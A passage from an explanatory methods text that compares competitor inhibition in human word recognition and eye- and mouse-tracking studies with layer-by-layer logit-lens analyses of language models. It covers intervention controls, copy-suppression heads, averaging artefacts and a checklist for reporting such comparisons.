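Norris and McQueen report that Merge B, a Bayesian relative of Shortlist B, simulates the earlier findings from decisions about spliced words. Whether a Bayesian model also predicts the looks depends on the linking hypothesis, as the following example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a vowel with traces of "p" is equally unlikely under every candidate, and that a vowel with traces of "k" is eight times as likely under "neck" as under the others.

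| Candidate | Before the traces | After traces of "p" | After traces of "k" |
|---|---|---|---|
| net | 45% | 45% | 11% |
| neck | 45% | 45% | 87% |
| unrelated pictured words | 10% | 10% | 2% |

"Net" is much less probable after the "k" traces, although nothing has inhibited it. If a neck is on the screen, the model therefore predicts the observed order for the two misleading recordings without inhibition.

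The display without a neck is a better test, but its interpretation depends on how word probabilities are converted into looks. If looks depend only on each word's share among the pictured words, "net" has 82% after either vowel, so the Bayesian model predicts no difference. Dahan and colleagues found one, which favours inhibition under that assumption. But Allopenna and colleagues also scaled looks by the strength of the strongest pictured word. If we do the same and take 1 as the highest probability ever reached, the predicted looks to the net are 37% after the "p" traces and 9% after the "k" traces. The Bayesian model then predicts the delay too, because listeners keep looking at the central cross while an unpictured word is more probable.

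Comparing looks to the net with looks to the unrelated pictures would be a sharper test. In the table, "net" is four and a half times as probable as the unrelated words after either vowel. Inhibiting "net" specifically would reduce that ratio, much as inhibiting a token would reduce its margin over neutral tokens.

### The same test in a language model

A researcher can strengthen a competitor in a language model without changing the prompt. For "The capital of Illinois is", the researcher chooses a middle layer, say layer 18 of 30, and adds a vector to the internal state at the last position. One run adds a vector in the direction a lens decodes as "Chicago". Another adds an equally large vector for a word that is not a candidate, such as "Thursday", which serves the same purpose as "nep". A third run adds no vector. The researcher then tracks Springfield's margin over the neutral tokens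 through the later layers to the output, leaving "Thursday" out of the neutral set.

The table gives invented results for a vocabulary of Springfield, Chicago, "Thursday" and 20 neutral tokens. In the unchanged run, Springfield's final margin is 6, Chicago's is 4 and Springfield's probability is 84%. Adding the Chicago vector raises Chicago's final margin to 7 in every row.

| What happens to Springfield | Margin after adding "Thursday" | Margin after adding "Chicago" | Probability after adding "Chicago" |
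|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of share only | 6 | 6 | 27% |
| General disruption | 4 | 4 | 5% |
| Inhibition | 6 | 4 | 5% |
| Disruption and inhibition | 5 | 3 | 2% |

Springfield's probability falls sharply in every row, so a drop in probability says little about the cause. The useful quantity is

inhibition = margin after adding "Thursday" − margin after adding "Chicago"

which is 0 in the first two rows and 2 in the last two.

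Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, show why the control matters. They used sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. For instance, after a sentence introduces Mary and John and continues "John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". In the fully trained Pythia 160M, they replaced the internal state at the second "John" with the state from a sentence that had a different name there. Mary's logit fell by 4.123 relative to John's. A random vector of the same size produced a fall of 4.126, so the fall came from losing the original state, and the new name contributed almost nothing. Without the random vector, the result might have looked like an effect of the new name.

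When an experiment adds a vector rather than substituting one, a random vector may be too weak a control, because it may have little effect on later layers if it doesn't encode anything they use. Vectors for several unrelated words make a fairer comparison.

### Overlapping directions and unnatural states

The directions for Chicago and Springfield probably overlap, since both are American cities. Some overlap among word directions is unavoidable because a lens has more of them than the state has dimensions. Suppose the two directions each have length 1 and their dot product is 0.5. Adding 3 units of "Chicago" then raises Chicago's score by 3 and Springfield's by 1.5, before any later layer acts. If later layers inhibited Springfield by 1.5, the two effects would cancel and the researcher would see no change in Springfield's score.

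The remedy is to subtract the part that affects Springfield:

d = Chicago direction − 0.5 × Springfield direction

Adding one unit of d leaves Springfield's score unchanged and raises Chicago's by 0.75, so 4 units raise Chicago's by 3. The researcher should correct for the neutral tokens in the same way, and apply these corrections to the "Thursday" vector too. Springfield's margin then starts out equal in both runs, so later layers must cause any difference that develops. A lens only approximates how those layers process a direction, so the test is worth repeating with a second lens.

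Vectors of equal length can still change the size of the state by different amounts, depending on what the state already contains. The final rescaling would then shrink Springfield's margin more in one run than in the other. Using one fixed scale for all runs prevents this.

The added vector could also create a state the model never produces by itself. A very large amount of "Chicago" could cause effects that play no part in ordinary processing. To choose a realistic amount, the researcher can measure Chicago's score at the same layer after "The largest city in Illinois is" and stay at or below that score. The researcher should also test several smaller amounts, because an effect that appears only at the largest amount is suspect.

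One can also run the test in reverse, by replacing the Chicago component already present with its average over ordinary text. If Chicago was holding Springfield back, Springfield's margin should rise, and by more than it would if an equally large unrelated component were removed. This version gives more direct evidence about what happens in an ordinary run.

Copying the complete state from "The largest city in Illinois is" would guarantee a natural state, but it would also change the question. Springfield's score might fall because the model no longer has "capital" at that position. Dahiya and Blondin faced a similar problem when they replaced the outputs of attention heads, because a replacement taken from one sentence could bring in a rival name. They used each head's average output over many sentences, with different names in both orders, so that no single name dominated.

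### Heads that lower a word already predicted

Later layers may also react to the added vector and partly undo it. The best-documented example is an attention head in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, described in *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023). Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict that "love" will come next because it has just appeared. The head detects this prediction, attends to the earlier "love" and lowers that word's logit, which raises the probability of the correct word, "war".

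McDougall and colleagues tested the head's weights with idealised inputs for each token in the vocabulary. For 95.72% of tokens, when the state predicted the token, the head attended most strongly to that token in the text. For 84.70%, when the head attended to the token, that token was among the ten it lowered most. They then disabled everything the head does except this mechanism and ran the model on ordinary web text. The reduced head retained 76.9% of the original's direct effect on the output probabilities.

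This is strong evidence of suppression, but the head lowers the same word that triggers it, whereas in TRACE an active word lowers other words. "War" gains only a larger share of the probability, and the head would lower "love" just as much if the model had never learned the word "war". The head also acts only when the predicted word already appears in the text. "The capital of Illinois is" does not mention Chicago, so the head would have no earlier "Chicago" to attend to. Listing both cities in the prompt could activate the head, which is another reason not to assume that the two versions of a question involve the same competition.

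#### How later layers compensate

Heads like this make it harder to interpret any intervention in an earlier layer. In GPT-2 Small, three heads copy "John" to the output for a similar sentence, in which "Mary" is the repeated name and "John" is the right continuation. Two later heads, including the one described above, suppress the prediction of "John", though not enough to change the answer. When McDougall and colleagues removed the effect of the three copying heads, the suppressing heads had less of a prediction to suppress and lowered it less. This accounted for 39% of the compensation by later heads. Backup heads, which had contributed little before, also began to copy "John".

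The suppressing heads can also compensate for each other. If the head in layer 10 is disabled, more of the copied prediction remains, and the head in layer 11 suppresses it more.

In the Chicago experiment, later layers might remove the added "Chicago" before it can affect Springfield. The researcher should therefore plot Chicago's margin alongside Springfield's. If Chicago's margin soon returns to its original level, an unchanged Springfield margin is weak evidence against inhibition. The researcher can then repeat the test while holding Chicago at the higher level after every layer, and do the same with "Thursday" for comparison.

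#### Suppression develops after copying

McClelland and Elman built inhibition into TRACE, but a language model has to learn any suppression it uses. Dahiya and Blondin tracked this learning in Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Early in training, all three ranked the repeated name, "John", above the correct "Mary". At its worst point, the smallest model ranked the correct name higher in only 32% of sentences, even though its predictions of ordinary text were still improving.

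Part of the cause was a group of heads that copied the repeated name. Replacing their outputs with averages raised Mary's logit relative to John's in every model. The head that would later suppress the repeated name was still almost inactive. In the smallest model, its attention to the second "John" rose from under 1% at the worst point to 85% a thousand training steps later and 93% at the end of training. At the same three points, its direct contribution to John's logit was −0.03, −1.34 and −6.22.

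Dahiya and Blondin then transplanted the head's final weights into the early models. This closed 35% to 68% of the gap between the early and final preference for "Mary", so what the head had learned was enough to reverse the early preference on many sentences. Promotion and suppression develop separately, and a model can promote a candidate strongly for a time before it learns to suppress it.

The experiment does not show that "Mary" inhibits "John". The head attends to the repeated name, so repetition alone could explain why "John" falls. The researchers did not vary the strength of "Mary" to see whether the head's output changed.

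### Recalled facts against copied text

In an earlier study, *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) used prompts that contradicted a fact the model had learned, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model could recall "Apple" or copy "Google". GPT-2 Small favored the copied word in 96% of 10,000 such prompts.

Applying the logit lens to each head's output showed that the same two suppressing heads, in layers 10 and 11, supplied about 70% of the total contribution in favour of the recalled answer. They favoured "Apple" by attending to "Google" and lowering its score, not by promoting "Apple". Disabling both heads cut the share of recalled answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. Multiplying their attention to the copied word by five instead raised the share to about 50%. A similar change to three heads in the larger Pythia-6.9B raised its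 share from 30% to about 50%.

These interventions show that the heads affect which answer wins, but not that "Apple" causes them to act. McDougall and colleagues' account suggests that the heads respond to the prediction of "Google" and would do the same if the model knew nothing about the iPhone. One could test this with an invented product that has no known maker. If the heads lower "Google" just as much in that case, "Apple" does not cause the suppression, even though it benefits from it.

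Ortu and colleagues also found that models gave the recalled answer more often when the two answers were similar in meaning. For the most similar pairs, Pythia-6.9B gave the recalled answer almost 45% of the time. Their paper describes the models as confused by similar words, but overlapping directions could also explain the result. If the directions for "Google" and "Apple" overlap, copying "Google" also raises the score for "Apple" and narrows the gap between them.

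### Swapping two concepts

More recent experiments change two candidates at once. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a swap that uses the Jacobian lens's directions for two words. If V contains the two directions and c the amount of each in the state h, then

new state = h + V(c′ − c)

where c′ is c with the two amounts exchanged. A state with 3 units of "Chicago" and 1 of "Springfield" would end up with 1 and 3. The calculation of c takes the overlap between the directions into account, and everything in the state outside them stays the same.

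These swaps can change the result of multi-step reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". After the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" in its internal state, it answered "6". Across 50 prompts that required an unstated intermediate fact, swapping that fact produced the matching answer in 70% of trials for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% for Haiku 4.5.

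The direction for "ant" might already have contained some "6", in which case the swap would have inserted the answer directly. To check, the researchers also swapped the answers at different depths. Swapping the intermediate facts took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that later layers computed the new answer from the new fact. The same check would be useful for Chicago and Springfield, since a city's direction may carry information about its state.

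A swap can't test for inhibition because it lowers one word and raises the other in the same step. If Chicago falls as Springfield rises, the swap itself has caused both changes. The paper also describes adding a single word's direction, which is closer to the test needed here if the researcher corrects for overlap and measures the other word against neutral tokens.

The paper reports that concepts compete to some extent for a place in the limited set that the lens can read. This could be because any new concept displaces others, rather than because two answers compete with each other. Adding "Thursday" would help to distinguish these explanations, since under the first it should displace other concepts as much as "Chicago" does.

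### What would count as inhibition

If Chicago holds Springfield back, strengthening Chicago should lower Springfield's margin more than strengthening unrelated words does, and the difference should arise in later layers. Strengthening Chicago more should lower the margin further, and removing the Chicago already present should raise it. The same should be true of other pairs, such as Detroit and Lansing.

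Houston's margin would show how specific the effect is. If it falls as much as Springfield's, a strong city name probably lowers the margins of other city names in general. That would still be inhibition, since Chicago's strength causes the fall, but it would not depend on Chicago and Springfield being rival answers to the question.

Finding the component responsible would strengthen the evidence that Chicago holds Springfield back. A head or neuron should respond to Chicago's strength and lower Springfield's score, and blocking its response to Chicago should restore Springfield's margin. The copy-suppression head meets a similar standard, but it lowers the score of the same word it detects.

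Even this would show inhibition in only one direction. In TRACE, "beaker" and "beetle" inhibit each other, and as one weakens it inhibits the other less, so a small lead grows. To show the same process in a language model, a researcher would also have to strengthen Springfield in a separate run and show that Chicago falls. They would then have to show that the effects build on each other across layers, with Chicago at layer 18 weakening Springfield by layer 21, and the weaker Springfield inhibiting Chicago less by layer 24. Holding Springfield at its original level at layer 21 should remove Chicago's later gain.

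## Summarising the curves and comparing them with human data

A candidate curve for a 40-layer model has 40 points, while a person answering the same question produces one response time. To compare them, a researcher has to reduce the curve to a few numbers. Kuribayashi and colleagues compared readers with one layer at a time. Hu and colleagues summarised the whole curve and asked whether people also find it hard to answer the questions on which a model's leading answer changes from layer to layer.

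### Questions with a tempting wrong answer

They tested 18 language models, three sizes from each of six families, ranging from the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to Llama-3.1 405B. They also tested two vision transformers, which classify pictures. They used six tasks.

| Task | Example | Items with / without a tempting wrong answer | Human measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, recall | Illinois: Springfield, not Chicago | 42 / 20 | accuracy, response time, typing |
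| Capitals, recognition | the same, with both cities listed | 42 / 20 | accuracy, response time |
| Animal categories | whale: mammal, not fish | 6 / 13 | accuracy, response time, mouse paths |
| Gender cues | a carpenter who is a grandmother: woman, not man | 40 / 40 | none |
| Syllogisms | valid or invalid | 48 / 144 | accuracy, response time |
| Distorted pictures | one of 16 kinds of object | no such pairs | accuracy, response time |

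A syllogism has a tempting wrong answer when its logic conflicts with what people believe, for example when a valid argument leads to an implausible conclusion.

The idea of a competitor here comes from dual-process theories of reasoning, not from the cohort model. According to these theories, people often think of an intuitive answer first and then correct it by slower thought. Chicago is tempting because it comes to mind easily, although the question contains everything needed to reject it from the start, whereas in the cohort model "beetle" remains a candidate until new sound rules it out. Dual-process theories therefore suit curves across layers better than the cohort model does. But they also claim that two kinds of thinking are involved, which crossing curves can't establish. A single process that adds up evidence would produce the same crossing if general associations with Illinois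 took effect before the information about capitals.

Hu and colleagues collected the human data on capitals themselves. In the recall task, 56 Americans typed their answers while the software logged every keystroke. The researchers measured accuracy, response time, the number of backspaces, the number of keypresses relative to the length of the answer, and when the person started typing the final answer. Another 41 people chose between the two cities by pressing a key. Neither group saw the 20 questions without a tempting wrong answer, so there is no human evidence that the tempting cities caused the difficulty with capitals.

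The animal categorisation data came from an earlier experiment, in which 108 people moved a mouse cursor from the bottom of the screen to one of two categories in the top corners. If someone heads partly towards "fish" before reaching "mammal", the path bends. Hu and colleagues used four measures: the area between the path and a straight line, the largest distance from that line, the number of left-right reversals and the time of greatest acceleration.

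### Two numbers for one curve

Both of their main measures start from the log odds of the target over the competitor at each layer, read with the logit lens:

d = log P(target) − log P(competitor)

If d is −2, the competitor is about 7.4 times as probable as the target. Let m be the lowest value of d at any layer, which is the competitor's greatest lead. The change-of-mind score is

score = 0, if m is 0 or more
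score = (the lower of 0 and the final d) − m, if m is below 0

The second measure, the decision layer, is the layer from which the target stays level or ahead until the end. If there is no such layer, the last layer counts as the decision layer. The table shows both measures for three invented prompts in a six-layer model.

| Prompt | d at layers 1 to 6 | Score | Decision layer |
|---|---|---|---|
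| A | −0.5, −1.5, −2.0, −0.4, 0.8, 2.0 | 2.0 | 5 |
| B | −0.5, −2.0, −3.0, −2.5, −1.5, −1.0 | 2.0 | 6 |
| C | −2.0, 0.5, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

For prompt A, m is −2.0 and the final d is positive, so the score is 0 − (−2.0), or 2.0. The score is meant to detect this pattern. For prompt B, m is −3.0 and the final d is −1.0, so the score is −1.0 − (−3.0), which is also 2.0. But for prompt B the competitor leads at every layer, so the model never switches to the correct answer, and the competitor's lead only shrinks.

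Prompt C gets the same score because of a single reading at layer 1, where the logit lens is often unreliable. The score uses the lowest d at any layer, so one bad reading can determine it. Researchers who use this score should leave out the layers where the lens failed its checks, and should separately count the prompts in which the lead passes from a competitor to the target.

The formula for the decision layer in the paper's second version (May 2025) appears to contain a mistake. It takes the maximum of all layers from which d stays at or above 0, but the paper describes the decision layer as the point where the model begins to prefer the correct answer consistently, which is the minimum. For prompt A, layers 5 and 6 both qualify, so the formula gives 6 instead of 5. Whenever the model's final answer is right, the last layer qualifies, so the formula would always give the last layer. Hu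 and colleagues presumably computed the minimum, because their decision layers differ between conditions.

Even with the minimum, the decision layer doesn't distinguish a model that gets the answer right only at the last layer from one that gets it wrong, because both are assigned the last layer. If a model makes more errors on questions with a tempting wrong answer, its average decision layer will be later for those questions, even if it settles equally early whenever it is right. Reporting accuracy separately and averaging the decision layer over correct answers only solves this problem.

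### What the models did

Averaged over models, both measures were generally higher for items with a tempting wrong answer, but the change-of-mind score did not show the expected pattern for gender cues or syllogisms.

That exception matters because the gender task is the best-controlled comparison, and it gives no evidence that models first favour the tempting answer and then abandon it. It is the only task that uses the same 40 professions in both conditions, changing only "grandmother" to "grandfather" or the reverse. For capitals and animals, the two conditions contain different items, which may also differ in word frequency and other properties. One possible explanation is that the score works poorly for the gender task. Another is that part of the effect for capitals and animals comes from the choice of items.

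Three models show the range of results on the capital-city questions. OLMo-2 13B, a mid-sized model, ranked tempting wrong cities like Chicago above the right answer in its middle layers, but ranked the right answer higher in later layers. The smallest GPT-2 ranked the tempting city higher throughout, and Llama-3.1 405B ranked the right one higher throughout. On the questions without a tempting answer, all three models ranked the right city higher throughout.

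Mid-sized models generally had the highest change-of-mind scores. This makes sense if small models stay with the tempting answer and large ones favour the right answer from early on, since a steady preference for either answer gives a score near 0. But mid-sized models also had the highest scores on items without a tempting answer, so something about these models makes the lead change more often or by more even when there is no obvious competitor. The largest models had the earliest decision layers in both conditions, and the difference between the conditions shrank as models grew. The models have between 12 and 126 layers, so comparisons of their decision layers should use fractions of depth.

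### Predicting human responses

The second experiment tested whether layer-by-layer measures help predict what people do. Most earlier work used only the model's final output, so Hu and colleagues built a baseline regression from four final-layer measures: the uncertainty of the whole prediction, the rank and log probability of the right answer, and its log odds over the wrong one. They then added one layer-based measure at a time and calculated a Bayes factor to compare how well the regressions with and without it explained the data.

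The researchers tried 14 layer-based measures, including the change-of-mind score, the decision layer, sums over all layers (such as total uncertainty), and the layers at which various quantities changed fastest. Adding a measure to the baseline improved the prediction in many cases. This was also true when the baseline used measures from the middle layer instead, and for the vision models. In the language tasks, measures of confidence in the right answer tended to explain accuracy best, and measures of uncertainty response times, typing and mouse paths. The vision models did not show this pattern.

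Larger models predicted human responses better for syllogisms and for choosing between two capitals, but worse for animal categories. For recalling capitals, the benefit of size levelled off.

Three of the 14 measures summarise how strongly the layers boost one answer over the other, and the calculation behind them bears on suppression. For each layer, Hu and colleagues applied the lens to the change in the residual stream, giving a change t for the target and c for the competitor. They then calculated

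difference = t − c
size difference = |t| − |c|

Suppose a layer raises Springfield by 2 and leaves Chicago alone. The difference and the size difference are both 2, which counts as boosting the right answer. If the layer instead lowers Chicago by 2 and leaves Springfield alone, the difference is still 2 but the size difference is −2, which would count as suppressing the wrong answer. They report finding no layers of the second kind.

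This agrees with the early evidence that models mostly promote candidates, but the calculation has no neutral reference tokens. If the layer that lowers Chicago also adds 3 to every token's logit, Springfield changes by 3 and Chicago by 1. Both numbers are then 2, and the layer counts as boosting Springfield, even though the added 3 doesn't change the model's probabilities. Subtracting the average change in neutral tokens first would fix this.

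### How much the predictions show

With 14 layer-based measures, 18 language models and 16 human measures, the language tasks allow about 4,000 combinations, and some will fit the human data well by chance. The animal task has only 19 animals, so an unrelated measure has roughly a 5% chance of explaining at least 21% of the variation in people's average responses. That task alone has about 1,500 combinations, so about 75 could reach that level by chance. The researchers present the second experiment as a broad, systematic search, and it is useful as one. A stronger test would choose a single measure using one set of questions and then try it on another.

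The regressions also make the human data look more extensive than they are. Fifty-six people answering 42 questions produce up to 2,352 responses, but the model gives the same decision layer for Illinois whoever is answering. Only the 42 questions provide independent evidence about the decision layer. In most tasks, Hu and colleagues allowed for the fact that some people are slower than others, but not for the fact that some questions take everyone longer. If Illinois happens to be slow for a reason unrelated to competition, each of the 56 people seems to confirm whatever measure is also high for Illinois. (For syllogisms, they allowed for differences between items, because the data did not identify individual people.)

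Another problem with the animal task is that the baseline has almost as many coefficients as there are animals. It includes the four final-layer measures and all their interactions, which makes 16 coefficients counting the constant. These measures vary only from animal to animal, and there are only 19 animals, so an added measure can improve the fit by accounting for one or two unusual ones.

A real correlation between decision layers and response times could also come from the length of the answers, even if neither the model nor the person had any competing answer. In the recall task, response time runs until the person submits the answer, so it includes typing, and "Tallahassee" takes longer to type than "Salem". Long names also tend to have more tokens, which can make the answer first appear at a later layer. The time at which people began typing their final answer largely avoids this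 problem, but the software recorded it for only 30 of the 56 participants.

Hu and colleagues suggest that similar properties of a question may make it easier or harder for both models and people, and their results support this. But models and people may still reach their answers by different processes. For example, a rare word might slow a reader and need more layers in a model for unrelated reasons. Hu and colleagues also leave open whether one run through a model is more like one person's thinking or an average over many people. This matters because an average can look very different from any one person's thinking.

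### How averaging creates gradual change

To plot one curve for a whole set of prompts, researchers usually average over them. The average can show a pattern that appears in none of the individual prompts. The next table gives invented log odds for two pairs of prompts.

| Prompt | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early switch | −2 | −2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
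| Late switch | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Average** | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Always wrong | −3 | −3 | −2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Always right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **Average** | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

In the first pair, each prompt switches abruptly from the competitor to the target. The average passes through 0 at layers 3 and 4, as if the two answers were tied, although neither prompt is ever close to a tie. With fifty prompts that switch at different layers, the average would climb smoothly, just as the average of listeners' looks can climb smoothly when they switch abruptly on every trial.

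The second pair is more misleading. The average crosses from the competitor to the target between layers 3 and 4, but neither prompt does, since the model is wrong throughout on one and right throughout on the other. A model that gets half of the capitals right could produce an average curve like this without changing its answer on any prompt. Calculating the change-of-mind score for each prompt before averaging, normally a good precaution, doesn't help here. The prompt with the wrong answer scores 2 because the model's preference for the competitor weakens, the other scores 0, and the average is 1.

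Eye-tracking researchers can't avoid the problem by plotting single trials. Each trial consists only of zeros and ones, because a person is either looking at an object or not (Mirman, Dixon and Magnuson, 2008). A language model gives a graded value at every layer for every prompt, so interpretability researchers can plot the curve for each prompt.

### Checking single trials with a computer mouse

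Psychologists turned to mouse paths partly because a hand, unlike an eye, can move toward a point between two objects. Spivey, Grosjean and Knoblich (2005), in *Continuous attraction toward phonological competitors*, showed 42 students two pictures in the top corners of a screen, for example a candle with either a candy or a jacket. Half a second later, the students heard one of the names and clicked on the matching picture. They had usually begun moving the mouse before the word started, so the sound could change the path of the movement. The computer recorded 30 to 60 mouse positions on a typical trial, compared with two to four fixations per second in eye tracking.

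When the other picture had a similar name, students chose the wrong picture on 8.9% of trials, compared with 2.5% otherwise. On correct trials, their paths were longer, averaging 30.4 centimetres compared with 26.7, and bent more towards the other picture. But averaging could also have produced this bend if the students went straight to the candle on most trials and, on a few, headed for the candy before turning back.

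To check, Spivey and colleagues looked at the distribution of the bends on individual trials. If there were two kinds of trial, the distribution might have two peaks. They used the bimodality coefficient, which for a large sample is approximately

b = (skewness² + 1) / (excess kurtosis + 3)

The bimodality coefficient combines a distribution's skewness (how lopsided it is) and excess kurtosis (how heavy its tails are compared with a bell curve). It is 0.33 for a bell curve, 0.555 for a flat distribution and 1 for two equal, separate spikes. Values above 0.555 suggest more than one peak. The coefficient was 0.381 for trials with similar names and 0.366 for the others, both below 0.555. After Spivey and colleagues equalised the averages and spreads of the two distributions, their shapes were nearly the same, and both were more sharply peaked than a bell curve. They concluded that the competitor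 pulled slightly on each movement.

These checks are evidence against an even split between straight and redirected paths, but weaker evidence against a small minority of redirected ones. Suppose 90% of bends follow a bell curve and the other 10% follow the same curve shifted by three standard deviations. The mixture's coefficient is 0.41, well below the cutoff. *Pushing forward in embodied cognition* warns that a small subset of trials can pull an average path towards the competitor. It also argues that a path which bends but stays on the correct side may only mean that the person decided later.

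Later work has found more abrupt changes. *Lost to translation* describes paths that go directly to the wrong option and then move horizontally to the correct one. It treats each of these paths as two successive responses rather than continuous competition, and detects them by a sharp turn near the wrong option. In *Movement tracking of psychological processes*, Wulff, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) report that recent results suggest thought influences movement intermittently, not continuously as early studies had assumed. Their tutorial uses the same whale-or-fish task that Hu and colleagues borrowed.

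The measures of bending that Hu and colleagues tried to predict are therefore ambiguous. A large average area for "whale" could mean that everyone's hand drifted a little towards "fish", or that a few people's hands went all the way to "fish" and came back. A model measure could predict that average equally well in either case. Sorting the paths into types first would show which of the two the model measure predicts.

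Researchers can apply the same checks to a model. A histogram of the layer where each prompt switches would show whether a gradual average hides abrupt switches. A histogram of the competitor's greatest lead on each prompt would show whether a few prompts account for its average lead. With only 42 prompts, looking at all the curves is better than relying on a bimodality coefficient, which needs a large sample.

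Mouse tracking also offers a closer human counterpart to the decision layer than response time does. *A web-based mouse-tracking task for early perceptual language processing* describes a measure called decision time, the last moment at which a person turned towards the target. Both measures leave out earlier moves towards the target that were later reversed. Comparing them would at least match two measures with the same definition, though a mouse path still needs its own linking hypothesis.

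### Fitting a curve for every prompt

Single curves are informative but hard to compare by eye. Growth-curve analysis, a method that Mirman and the two co-authors adapted from research on child development and other slow changes, describes each curve with a few numbers and tests what affects them. For log odds d at depth x on prompt i, a simple version is

d = aᵢ + bᵢx + cᵢx² + error

With suitably scaled terms, a is the average height of the curve, b its overall slope and c how sharply it rises and falls. Each of these then has its own equation, for example

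aᵢ = overall average + effect of the condition + prompt i's own deviation

The last term allows Illinois to differ from Michigan for reasons unrelated to the condition. The condition counts as having an effect only if it shifts the curves consistently relative to how much prompts vary anyway.

Mirman used the method to analyse participants' looks at target pictures in an experiment with 128 spoken words. The curves were higher throughout for common words and for words with few competitors that begin the same way. Curves for words with few similar-sounding neighbours had about the same average height as curves for words with many, but a steeper slope. An average over the whole period would have missed this difference. Some of Hu and colleagues' measures are sums over all layers, so they could miss the same kind of difference in a model.

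The method also revealed a change with learning. After one day of training on invented words such as "pibo", people's looks to onset competitors and to rhymes followed nearly the same course. After a second day, the curves for onset competitors were higher and rose and fell more sharply.

The average of many fitted polynomials (the sums of powers in the first equation) is the polynomial that fits the average curve. This isn't true of S-shaped curves. Suppose Springfield's share rises from 10% to 90% within two layers on every prompt, but the midpoint of the rise varies evenly between layers 10 and 20. On the average curve, the same rise takes about eight layers. A researcher who fitted an S-curve to the average would conclude that the model changes its answer about four times as slowly as it does on any single prompt. The researcher can still use S-curves by fitting one to each prompt and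 then averaging the results.

Polynomials have weaknesses too. If one curve is higher than another throughout, or has the same shape but rises earlier, the fit may show only a difference in average height. For a language model, the first case would mean that Springfield has more support at every layer, and the second that it gains support sooner. Reporting the decision layer as well helps to distinguish them. A low-order polynomial also turns a sudden jump into a gentle slope, so the fitted curves should be plotted with the original points. Neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream, so forty layers provide far fewer than forty independent measurements. Mirman raises the same objection to analyses that treat successive time windows as independent.

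To compare the model with people, the researcher can put the summary for each prompt into a regression such as

response time = constant + k × decision layer + person's deviation + question's deviation + error

Because each question has its own deviation in the regression, 56 responses to Illinois don't count as 56 independent pieces of evidence about its decision layer. The regression should also include the answer's length, its frequency and the model's final output. If k is still clearly above 0, the decision layer predicts something about people that these simpler properties do not.

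### A reporting checklist

- State the formula for each summary measure, the layers it covers and its value for one example prompt.
- Give the model's accuracy in each condition, and calculate decision layers from correct answers only.
- Report how many prompts pass from a competitor's lead to a target's lead.
- Plot every prompt's curve behind the average, with a histogram of the layers where they switch.
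- Use the same items in both conditions where possible, and otherwise list how the items differ.
- List every measure, model and human response tried, including the ones that predicted nothing.
- Allow for differences between items as well as between people, and include answer length and word frequency.
- Test the chosen measure on questions that played no part in choosing it.
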